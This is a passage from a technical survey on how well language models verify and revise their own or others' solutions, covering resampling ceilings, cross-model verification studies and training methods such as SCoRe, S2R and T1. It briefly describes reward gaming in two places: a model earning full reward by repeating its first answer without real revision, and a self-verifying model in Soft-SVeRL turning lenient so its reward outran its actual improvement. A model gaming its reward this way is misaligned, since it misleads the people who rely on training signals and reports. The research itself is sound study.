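In the SCORE experiments, GPT-4's verdicts made revision worthwhile and GPT-3.5's made it harmful, so the required verifier strength lies between the two for one refiner on one dataset. The general requirement is easier to work out for a system that never revises. In such a system, the generator writes a solution, the verifier accepts or rejects it, and after a rejection the generator starts again from scratch. With no refiner to turn right answers into wrong ones, only the generator's accuracy and the verifier's two error rates matter.

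### The ceiling on resampling

Suppose the generator solves a problem with probability p on each attempt. The verifier accepts a right solution with probability p·TPR, accepts a wrong one with probability (1 − p)(1 − TNR), and otherwise rejects, with probability r. The system returns a right answer on attempt k if it rejected the first k − 1 attempts and attempt k is both right and accepted. Adding up these chances over all k gives a geometric series:

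$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} r^{\,k-1}\, p\,\text{TPR} \;=\; \frac{p\,\text{TPR}}{1-r} \;=\; \frac{p\,\text{TPR}}{p\,\text{TPR}+(1-p)(1-\text{TNR})}$$

With p = 0.4, TPR = 0.9 and TNR = 0.8, each attempt has a 36% chance of producing an accepted right answer and a 12% chance of producing an accepted wrong one. As the number of attempts increases, accuracy therefore approaches 0.36/0.48, or 75%. It reaches 72% within five attempts, and unlimited further attempts would add only 3 points. Accuracy levels off because drawing more samples does not lower the chance that an accepted solution is wrong, as Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*.

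The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is right by TPR/(1 − TNR), which is 4.5 here, so odds of 2 to 3 become 3 to 1. In this example, missed errors lower the ceiling far more than false alarms do, because a false alarm mostly just leads to another attempt. Eliminating every false alarm would raise the ceiling from 75% to 77%, while halving the missed errors would raise it to 86%.

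Rearranging the formula shows how good the verifier must be. The table gives the largest share of wrong solutions the verifier can accept while still reaching a target accuracy, assuming it accepts 90% of correct ones.

| Accuracy of a single attempt | Missed errors allowed for 80% | Missed errors allowed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 40% | 15% | 3.2% |
| 70% | 53% | 11% |

The ceiling applies to each problem separately, so using a test set's average accuracy in the formula overstates the average ceiling. Suppose the generator solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. With the same verifier as before, their ceilings are 98% and 33%, which average 65%. Using their average success rate of 50% in the formula gives 82%.

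### Resampling programs until they pass the tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Each problem comes with a few unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check its output, and extended versions of both sets add many more. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests as the answer key. One problem asks for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a program that also cut off everything after the decimal point, but the program passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

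Among programs that passed the original tests, the share that was actually correct rose almost linearly with the model's single-attempt accuracy. For many of the weaker models, this share was lower than GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so no amount of resampling would let them match it. With the same verifier, a model with lower single-attempt accuracy will have a smaller share of correct programs among those that pass, even if its mistakes are no subtler.

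More attempts can also make the accepted answers worse. Stroebl and colleagues found that most problems were either easy or hard for a given model, and they approximated Llama 3.1 8B's performance on HumanEval with two problem types. In this approximation, Llama solves 58% of the problems with probability 0.87 and the other 42% with probability 0.13. Every correct program passes the tests, and so does a quarter of the wrong ones. Under these assumptions, a program accepted on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time. This falls to 58% on the second attempt and 42% on the third, because most of the easy problems already have an accepted program by then.

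If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, this system should stop after two attempts. If it does ten times as much harm, the system is not worth using. In the actual data, with harm four times the benefit, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models plotted. The limit also depends on the model. Code Llama's accepted programs got worse much more slowly as attempts increased, so it could usefully make many more attempts when wrong programs did little harm.

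A system that has many problems to solve on one budget can exploit the same pattern. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, proved that such a system solves more problems if it tries each one once and returns to the failures later than if it resamples each problem until it is solved. An imperfect verifier is enough, as long as it accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones (that is, its rates of missed errors and false alarms add up to less than 1).

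In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) varied the verifier's strength directly by building artificial verifiers that rejected 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of Qwen3-8B's wrong solutions. They tested these on programming problems that the model solved in some, but fewer than 70%, of its attempts. Extra samples helped mainly when the verifier was strong, as the formula predicts. For a problem with a 30% success rate and a verifier that accepts every right solution, the ceilings at the four rejection rates are 30%, 36%, 46% and 63%.

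Their own method uses no verifier. It trains the model on practice problems that the model generates from the target problem, which raised accuracy by 35 percentage points. It made almost no difference on problems that Qwen3-8B solved in at most a tenth of its attempts, which are also the ones where resampling needs the best verifier.

### The generation-verification gap

The resampling formula takes the verifier's error rates as given. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, asked how much a language model's own verdicts can add. They defined the generation-verification gap between a generator f and a verifier g as

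$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\bigl(f[w_g]\bigr) - J(f)$$

J(f) is the generator's average accuracy, and f[w_g] is the same generator after the verifier has reweighted its solutions, for instance by discarding those with low scores. If 40% of the solutions to a problem are correct before filtering and 46% of those that remain are correct, the gap is 6 percentage points. A second measure, the relative gap, divides each problem's gain by the largest gain possible, which gives 6/60, or 10%, in this example.

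The models were base models, meaning that they had not yet had any training to follow instructions. Each wrote 128 solutions per problem on GSM8K and MATH and then judged them. For the smallest, including Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, Song and colleagues report a gap of zero or less with nearly every way of asking for a verdict. (The exceptions could be sizeable. Qwen-2 0.5B had a gap of 3.4 points when they ranked solutions by the probability it gave to the label "Correct".)

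When the models reasoned in writing before giving a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew steadily, roughly with the logarithm of pre-training compute. The absolute gap did not, since a better generator leaves fewer errors to remove. When different models were paired as generator and verifier, the gap widened with a larger verifier and narrowed with a larger generator.

### Fifteen models checking one another

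Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, ran the pairing experiment on a much larger scale with newer models. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, each as both generator and verifier. They drew 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 problems in reasoning about short texts from 12 benchmarks. Every model attempted every problem 64 times, and they measured each problem's difficulty by the average success rate across the 15 models. Each model then verified up to eight solutions per problem from each generator, half of them correct where possible. It reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, without seeing the answer key.

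Verifiers accepted a larger share of correct solutions (TPR) as problems got easier, but the share of wrong solutions they rejected (TNR) showed no consistent trend. Zhou and colleagues summarise the two rates by their average, balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%.

Overall, models that solved more problems were also better verifiers, and the relation was almost linear. Splitting the problems by difficulty gave a less tidy picture:

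- On problems of medium difficulty, with success rates of 40–50%, checking ability rose in a straight line with solving ability (the correlation was above 0.9).
- On hard mathematics problems, with success rates of 10–30%, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%. Within that band, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the slightly easier problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet the two were almost equally good at checking.
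- On the easiest problems, solving ability stopped being informative because nearly everyone had it. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved almost all of them, but their balanced accuracy differed by about 10 points.

A verifier with a balanced accuracy of 65% helps little on a hard problem. If it correctly classifies 65% of correct solutions and 65% of incorrect ones, its acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by 1.86. Resampling would then raise accuracy from 20% to at most 32%.

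The generator's strength had its largest effect on missed errors. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. If it accepts 95% of correct solutions from both, its acceptance triples the odds that a Llama-3.1-8B solution is correct but multiplies the odds for a Qwen3-32B solution by only 1.1, which is barely worth the computation.

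To keep the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues measured these rejection rates only on problems that every model got wrong at least once, so the rates could differ on a broader mix. The trend also appeared with the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with two other prompts, and with two Qwen3 models that reason at length before giving a verdict. These two reasoning models had the advantage of catching more errors as problems became easier.

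### Why verifiers fail on problems they can't solve

Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare their answer with the one they are judging. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to have matching contents. A 3-billion-parameter model correctly answered 1/3, but GPT-4o, as the verifier, calculated 1/5 and rejected it.

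To see how common this is, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini read a large sample of GPT-4o's verdicts. In 39.1% of the false alarms on hard problems, the verifier wrote a full or partial solution that contained a mistake. The share was smaller on easier problems. This supports their explanation, but it can't show that the mistakes caused the rejections, because a verifier already set to reject a right answer will tend to write something false in support of the rejection.

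The same tendency can make a verifier do worse than guessing. If a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one, it rejects every right solution and accepts the half of the wrong solutions that match its answer. Its balanced accuracy is then only 25%. Zhou and colleagues use this to explain why verifiers scored below 50% on hard reasoning questions, some of which had just three options.

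Comparing answers explains the missed errors less well. Open-ended mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, so a verifier that always solved the problem independently and compared answers should reject most wrong solutions, even if its own answer was wrong too. Yet Qwen2.5-72B accepted 83% of Qwen3-32B's wrong solutions. In many of these cases it probably followed the written reasoning and found no error, though strong models may also make some of the same mistakes.

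The kinds of errors the models made support this reading. When asked for the chance that two numbers drawn from the first six primes have an even sum, Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case among the even sums and concluded that the chance was 100%. A verifier can reject this solution without solving the problem, because the solution contradicts itself. Surface errors such as self-contradictions, arithmetic slips and missing answers became rarer as generators got stronger. When stronger models made mistakes, they more often overlooked a case early on and then reasoned consistently from there.

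### When a model judges its own work

In these results, small models make the errors that are easiest to catch, but they are also among the worst at catching errors. A small model judging its own solutions may therefore miss errors that Qwen2.5-72B would easily catch. When it can't solve a hard problem, it also has no correct answer to compare its solution with.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), a different group from the AutoPSV team, tested whether models are worse at judging their own work than that of other models. They compared 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks, grouping generator-verifier pairs by whether the verifier was the generator itself, another model from its family, or a model from a different family. They measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the generator's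 accuracy. It estimates how much unlimited resampling could raise accuracy. Verifier gain predicted the results of actual resampling across 144 pairs, more accurately with ten attempts than with three.

Models gained least from checking themselves and most from a verifier in another family. More accurate models didn't gain more from self-checking, and the strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, gained almost nothing. One likely reason is that their solutions already included checks. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, but in only 1–2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, which still gained somewhat from a separate check.

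The other explanation is that similar models share blind spots. Lu and colleagues measured how similar the text of two models' solutions was. Verifiers accepted wrong solutions more often when the pair was more similar. For verifiers from other families, the gain also shrank as similarity rose.

However, part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. A verifier with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.6 yields a gain of 20 points for a generator that is right half the time, but under 6 points for one that is right 90% of the time. A strong model that checks itself is paired with a strong generator, while its average gain over other families includes many weaker generators. The difference in gain would therefore exist even if the model's verdicts were equally reliable in both cases.

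The missed-error rates avoid that problem. Stronger verifiers accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and their own families, and slightly fewer from other families. But Zhou and colleagues found that a strong model's wrong solutions are hard for any verifier to catch, so some of this increase is unrelated to self-judgment. Settling the matter would require comparing equally strong verifiers from different families on the same generator's solutions. Without that comparison, the case for using a verifier from another family is reasonable but weaker than the case for using a more capable one.

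### Puzzles, mathematics and facts

Verification, like self-correction, helps more when answers are easy to check. Lu and colleagues found larger gains for Sudoku, Boolean satisfiability and mathematics than for questions about science and everyday knowledge, where checking a fact usually takes the same knowledge as recalling it.

Even when a task is easy to check in principle, the model must be able to carry out the check. Song and colleagues found that on small 4-by-4 Sudokus, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model raised its accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8% by filtering its answers with its own verdicts. The three smaller Qwen-2 models, with up to 7 billion parameters, gained nothing. On trivia questions, no Qwen-2 model gained as much as 1 percentage point.

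Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, nevertheless found a clear gap between recognition and recall of facts. They trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on invented facts such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to tell a true statement from a false one before they could produce the answer themselves. Later training on unrelated facts damaged recall more than recognition. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar gap on past share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers when the event had received some coverage but not much.

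The two findings are compatible because Song and colleagues had each model judge its own answers, while Davidson and colleagues supplied the false statements. A model that recalls the wrong name already treats that name as plausible, so it is likely to accept it again. Some factual knowledge may therefore help a model check another model's answers even if it adds little to self-checking.

Out-of-date facts are a particular risk for verifiers. After Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the new and the old one as correct. As verifiers, they would miss the outdated answers of a generator with older information.

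### Where a stronger verifier pays off

Replacing a weak verifier with a strong one helps most on medium-difficulty problems when the generator is not too strong. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers. Both recognised correct answers on the easiest problems, and neither was reliable on the hardest. Both missed most errors when the generator was strong. In all these cases the two verifiers improved results by similar amounts, usually 10 points or less.

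The best evidence for using a strong verifier comes from 181 mathematics problems with average success rates of 70–80%. On these problems, Gemma2-9B's accuracy was 10.3 points lower than Gemma2-27B's, but the difference fell to 2.5 points when GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions. However, verification works unusually well at this level of difficulty. Across whole domains, GPT-4o typically closed 30–50% of the difference between a weaker and a stronger generator.

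On the same 181 problems, GPT-4o alone scored 95.2%, Qwen3-4B alone scored 93.8%, and Qwen3-4B with GPT-4o as its verifier scored 95.4%. These differences are too small to rank the three, but GPT-4o used 193 tokens per problem when verifying and 482 when solving. Using a strong model as a verifier can therefore be worthwhile because it uses fewer of that model's tokens, even where it doesn't improve accuracy.

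To choose a verifier, Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring each candidate's balanced accuracy on a sample of the generator's own solutions, and using the larger model only if it scores clearly higher. This is better than choosing by general ability, but balanced accuracy, like F1, doesn't account for how the system will use the verdicts. The table compares two verifiers for a generator that is right 40% of the time. Its last row uses the refiner from the SCORE experiments, which corrected about 14% of wrong solutions and made about 68% of right ones wrong.

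| | Lenient verifier (TPR 90%, TNR 40%) | Strict verifier (TPR 40%, TNR 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 65% | 65% |
| Accuracy with unlimited resampling | 50% | 73% |
| Accuracy after one revision | 41% | 31% |

The strict verifier is much better for resampling, where rejecting a right answer only leads to another attempt. For revision, it is worse than no verifier because it sends most right answers to a refiner that usually makes them wrong.

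## Training experiments: teaching small models to check themselves

The models in those pairing experiments had no extra training in judging solutions. Several groups have since trained small models to judge or revise their own answers, hoping to make the models' judgments reliable enough to act on.

The generators have improved too. The two small models in the SCORE experiments solved under 40% of GSM8K. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that averages 94.3% on the 30 problems of AIME 2026 and scores 76.4% on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

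Few models of this size are as good, and among small models, training now matters far more than size. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports average scores over eight attempts on the 2025 AIME. Qwen3-8B scored 61% and Qwen3-4B 58%, while Ministral-3-8B scored 27%, Gemma 3 12B 18% and Llama-3.1-8B 0%.

VibeThinker can also check its own work. Raschka explains in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that the model writes 32 solutions, extracts five key claims from each and judges whether they hold. The system then weights the answers by those judgments. This raised the AIME score to 97.1%, a gain of less than one problem, and the IMO-AnswerBench score to 80.6%, a gain of about 17 problems. Part of the improvement may come from combining 32 attempts, as a plain vote does. Raschka also notes that the developers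 did not test each stage of training separately, so nobody can tell which stage produced the model's ability.

### Training a model only to judge its own answers

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, isolated the effect of training models to judge their own solutions. (They are a different group from the one that wrote *The Calibration Floor*.) They used reinforcement learning to train two versions of each of three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on the same mathematics problems. One version was rewarded for solving a problem, and the other only for judging its own solutions correctly.

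Training on verdicts worked as follows:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each problem, and a program compares their answers with the answer key.
2. The program discards malformed solutions, along with any problem for which all eight answers are wrong.
3. It selects equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, spread over many problems.
4. The model judges each selected solution and earns a reward if its verdict agrees with the key.

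Without the third step, a model that mostly fails could earn a high reward by rejecting everything.

Chen and colleagues then had all the models judge solutions by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

| Model | No extra training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

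The paper claims that learning to solve problems does not improve a model's judgment. This holds for the two smaller models but not for the largest, which both kinds of training helped about equally. The figures are overall accuracies, so they don't separate missed errors from false alarms.

The models trained only on verdicts also solved problems about as well as the models trained to solve them, and wrote much shorter solutions. These are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

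| Model | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to judge | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

One likely reason is that verifiers often solve a problem themselves before giving a verdict, so a reward for the verdict also rewards a correct solution. But this comparison leaves out the original models, so it doesn't show how much either kind of training helped. The difference in length could also arise because training to solve made solutions longer. The closest thing to a baseline is majority voting with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which reached 52.2% on MATH with the original model, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge, so solving ability improved modestly.

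The trained model's better judgment also added little to a vote. Taking its verdicts on its own solutions into account raised accuracy by 1.2 points on MATH and 1.4 on OlympiadBench, and made no difference on Minerva, a third benchmark. Using the original model's verdicts lowered accuracy on Minerva by 3.6 points. Training prevented this loss, but a vote already captured most of what the verdicts could contribute.

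In a test closer to self-correction, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into half-finished solutions to 1,545 problems, then had the 7-billion-parameter models continue from there. The model trained on verdicts reached the right answer clearly more often than the other two.

According to *FABSVer* (2026), reinforcement learning on answers alone often leaves models overconfident, and the usual remedy is to train them on solving and judging together. Chen and colleagues found it better to alternate, with a period of training on judging after every few steps of training on solving. Compared with training on solving alone, alternating raised accuracy by 2.5, 0.9 and 1.4 points for the three models, while mixing both tasks into every step changed it by +0.9, 0 and −1.7 points.

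Practice at revision can also improve first attempts. Wu and Raghunathan took a version of Qwen3-8B that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and trained it to revise its solutions using a verifier's comments, with the answer key still determining every reward. Without any verifier at test time, its first-attempt accuracy on their Hard problems rose from 36.7% to 47.7%, while more ordinary training brought no gain. Comments from the generator itself worked nearly as well as comments from the specially trained verifier. Averaged over the Hard and Hardest problems, first-attempt accuracy reached 29.8% with the generator's comments and 31.2% with the verifier's.

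### Leaving the arithmetic to a program

Some checks may be a poor use of a small model's capacity. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) had two Llama models check simple calculations with three-digit numbers. As the calculations grew longer, the 3-billion-parameter model stayed accurate, but the 1-billion-parameter model became much less accurate. Letting the smaller model write and run code removed most of the decline.

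Their method, also called T1, checks each candidate solution in two stages. In the first, the small model turns the solution's reasoning into a short program, an interpreter runs it, and the model compares the output with the solution's answer. A mismatch removes the candidate. In the second stage, a small reward model scores the survivors. The system selects

$$\hat S = \arg\max_{S_k} f(S_k; q)\cdot r(S_k; q)$$

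where f is 1 if the candidate passes the first stage and 0 if it fails, and r is the reward model's score. (In the experiments, T1 adds up the scores of candidates with the same answer, as in a weighted vote.) Both stages need training. GPT-4o-mini supplied examples of checks for the small model to imitate, and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model supplied step scores.

Small reward models trained to imitate larger verifiers still missed numerical errors. With the code filter added, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model choosing among up to 64 solutions beat a single answer from the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH. A 1-billion-parameter verifier that wrote out its reasoning also did better with the filter than an 8-billion-parameter one did without it.

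The comparison between generators does not use equal computation. Solutions averaged 574 tokens and the checking code averaged 611, so 64 candidates need about 76,000 tokens before any scoring. If computation per token is proportional to the number of parameters, the larger model could write about 16 solutions with the same computation, and voting among them would probably raise its accuracy too. Memory is the stronger argument for T1, since a phone may have room for a small model but not a large one.

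Kang and colleagues offer two theorems in support. The first concerns a verifier that must decide whether a + b = c, where a and b are below M. There are about 2M³ such statements, or two billion for numbers up to 999. According to the theorem, any learner with near-minimal error must store information about its training data that grows as M³, while a learner with a calculator doesn't need to store any. This can't be true of addition, because a learner that produces a correct addition routine whatever its training data makes no errors and stores nothing about that data. The argument does apply to facts that follow no rule, such as dates of birth, where a search tool replaces the calculator.

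The second theorem concerns a generator that is right half the time and a verifier that scores each answer 0 or 1. It proves that best-of-N selection improves whenever the verifier rejects more wrong answers and everything else stays the same. With two candidates and ties broken at random, accuracy works out as

$$\frac{1 + \text{TPR} + \text{TNR}}{4}$$

If the verifier accepts 90% of right answers (the TPR), raising the share of wrong answers it rejects (the TNR) from 60% to 90% raises accuracy from 62.5% to 70%. The theorem doesn't account for the right answers that a real filter also rejects. In this formula, a filter helps only if it raises the TNR by more than it lowers the TPR.

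That condition may explain where T1 fails. It raised accuracy on algebra, number theory and counting problems, and on the middle levels of difficulty, but lowered it on geometry and on the hardest problems. Geometric reasoning is difficult to turn into a short calculation, so the code is more likely to be wrong when the solution is right, and the filter can then remove a right answer that it has no way to restore.

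### Why imitating corrections fails

T1 chooses among finished solutions and never revises one. To train revision directly, the obvious approach is to collect examples in which a wrong solution becomes a right one and have the model imitate them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is not a small model, and then developed an alternative called SCoRe. (Despite the name, it is unrelated to the SCORE method of Zhang and colleagues.)

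The model answered each problem twice. The prompt for the second attempt included a warning that the first might contain an error. The table shows results on 500 MATH problems, with repaired answers (wrong, then right) and spoiled answers (right, then wrong) as shares of all problems.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
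| Imitating its own successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right answers that stayed right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Imitating pairs of wrong and right solutions | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus pairs of right solutions | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Kumar and colleagues identify two reasons why imitation fails. First, the examples contain the old model's mistakes. As training went on, the model got better at correcting those mistakes but worse at correcting the new ones it made itself. Second, the model can do well in training while barely revising its answers. The model in the fifth row never turned a wrong answer into a right one, or a right one into a wrong one.

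Reinforcement learning removes the first problem because the model practises on its current mistakes, but it does not remove the second. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second attempt, both attempts improved, but the gap between them did not grow. A model can earn full reward on the training problems by learning to get the first answer right and then repeating it.

SCoRe discourages this in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second attempt and penalises any drift of the first attempt away from the original model's behaviour. The model can then earn more only by making the second attempt better than the first. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement. With r₁ and r₂ equal to 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for the second attempt is

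$$r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

With α = 2, the reward is 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, 0 for giving a wrong answer both times, and −2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

The bonus could encourage wrong first attempts if it also influences how the model learns to write them. Counting the reward for the first attempt, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns a total of 3, but two right answers earn only 2. There is no sign of this effect, since first-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%.

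In one example, the model must find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. The first attempt reduces the product to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 and wrongly gives the remainder as 1. The second replaces the 8 with 1, gets 24 and gives the correct remainder, 3.

The paper's main result is a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Most of the improvement came from the share of problems that went from right to wrong on revision, which fell by 14.4 points. The share that went from wrong to right rose by only 1.2 points. After training, the model corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers, about the same rate as the LLaMA refiner in the SCORE experiments.

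Ordinary reinforcement learning on a single attempt reached 61.8%, so learning to revise added 2.6 points. The gain from revision fell from 4.4 points to 2.2 without the first stage and to 2.6 without the second stage's bonus. On HumanEval, a similarly trained Gemini 1.0 Pro improved from 52.4% to 64.6% on its second attempt, although it had been trained only on MBPP problems.

Revision with SCoRe also beats plain voting with the same number of solutions, which most prompted self-correction failed to do. With 32 solutions per problem, counting revisions, a plain vote raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 solutions, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5. Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of revision, so later rounds may help less.

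### How much of S2R's gain comes from self-checking

*S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) brought this approach to models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. An S2R model solves a problem, checks the answer and tries again if the check fails. Fine-tuning on examples with up to four attempts teaches this pattern, and reinforcement learning then improves it. Fine-tuning alone, on 3,111 examples, raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH from 51.0% to 81.6%.

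The examples favour checks that don't solve the problem again. Suppose the problem is to find the number that gives 39 when doubled and added to 27, and the answer is 6. The check is to substitute 6 and confirm that 27 + 2 × 6 = 39. Ma and colleagues had existing language models write these checks and kept the valid ones.

Their control experiments suggest that self-checking was not the main cause of the 30-point gain:

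| Training | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Solutions supplied with the dataset | 31.0% | 41.2% | 58.0% |
| Long solutions by a 32B reasoning model | 51.4% | 60.4% | 80.2% |
| S2R, fine-tuning only | 49.6% | 61.2% | 81.6% |
| S2R with reinforcement learning on answers | 55.0% | 64.8% | 84.4% |

Fine-tuning on the same number of long solutions from a larger model did nearly as well as S2R's fine-tuning. Qwen's instruction-trained version of the mathematics model did slightly better, at 83.2%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had not had instruction training before this, so almost any good set of worked solutions would probably have brought out ability it already had. The Llama model had already learned to follow instructions, and the same fine-tuning added only 1.6 points.

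Ma and colleagues report that after fine-tuning, the mathematics model corrected 6.52% of its wrong first answers and spoiled 1.96% of its right ones. On 500 problems, these percentages correspond to 6 of 92 wrong answers and 8 of 408 right ones, so 81.6% of the first answers were right, and revision lost two more problems than it gained. After reinforcement learning, the model corrected 12 of 88 wrong answers and spoiled 4 of 412 right ones, a net gain of eight problems, or 1.6 points. These counts come within two problems of the reported final accuracies. Learning to check may have improved the first answers, as in the experiment on verdicts, but checking and revising contributed almost nothing to the headline gain.

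Unlike LLaMA-2 in the SCORE experiments, the model failed mainly at repairing wrong answers, since its checks caught 67% of them after fine-tuning and 70% after reinforcement learning. Its reported verdict accuracy and precision imply that it also rejected about 40% of right answers after fine-tuning. False alarms at that rate would have made many right answers wrong with the SCORE refiner, but they did little harm here, probably because the model usually reached the same answer when it tried again.

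### Very small models and borrowed corrections

Models below 2 billion parameters are less suited to elaborate training, and *SAPO* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reduces the time needed to label their solution steps. A small verifier scores each step and identifies the most likely first error. The generator then completes the solution from just before and just after that point, and checking the resulting answers against the answer key shows whether the verifier was right. This takes between a third and a half of the time needed to test every step. The corrected labels train the verifier, whose scores then train the generator, and the cycle repeats.

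After three cycles of SAPO, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 34.2% on GSM8K, compared with 22.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 26.5% after fine-tuning and GRPO. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model also did better with SAPO (49.7%) than with GRPO (44.7%), but Qwen2.5-0.5B did better with GRPO (46.2%) than with SAPO (41.6%).

In *Project Aletheia*, Dixit, Liang and Telang (2026) tried to teach a small model to backtrack. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve Boolean satisfiability problems and record each wrong turn and how it backed out. A solver program confirmed 496 of the 500 final answers. The researchers trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the full records and another on the same records with the wrong turns removed.

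On 40 new problems, the first copy backtracked twice and the second never did. If each backtrack were equally likely to come from either copy, both would come from the first a quarter of the time. The measure also counted backtracking only when a conflict marker appeared, and only the first copy had seen that marker in training. Dixit and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept and don't report whether either copy solved more problems.

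### The outside verifier moves into training

None of these systems learned what a right answer is from its own judgment:

| Method | Source of correctness in training | Outside check in use |
|---|---|---|
| Training on verdicts | Answer key | None |
| T1 | GPT-4o-mini and a 7B reward model | Code interpreter |
| SCoRe | Answer key or unit tests | None |
| S2R | Answer key, with checks written by other models | None |
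| SAPO | Answer key | None |
| Project Aletheia | Gemini 2.5 Pro and a solver program | None |

VibeThinker fits the same pattern, since its training drew on stronger models, answer keys and code tests. In the SCORE experiments, the successful verifiers, GPT-4 and the answer key, were needed every time the system revised an answer. Most of these newer designs need a strong verifier only during training, and the small model works alone afterwards.

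This is useful in practice because the developer collects the labels once, and the model can then judge answers to problems that no answer key covers. But those judgments are unchecked predictions, which the model learned to make from an outside verifier's labels.

Training also goes wrong without an outside verifier. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) used a model as the verifier for its own reinforcement learning. The model became too lenient, so its reward rose more than its answers improved, and training needed explicit safeguards to prevent a collapse.

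*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) shows that the quality of the outside check matters. A model that started at 45.5% accuracy on MATH was trained repeatedly on its own GSM8K solutions and then retested on MATH. Its accuracy fell to 41.4% when the solutions went unchecked, levelled off at around 47% when a program checked only the answers, and reached 51.2% when the program also checked the reasoning.

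### Problems unlike the training set

That last experiment is also evidence of transfer, because practice on grade-school problems helped with competition problems. The improvement was largest in algebra and number theory and smaller in geometry and combinatorics, where checks on arithmetic reveal less. SCoRe's gain on HumanEval is another example of transfer, though MBPP and HumanEval contain similar problems.

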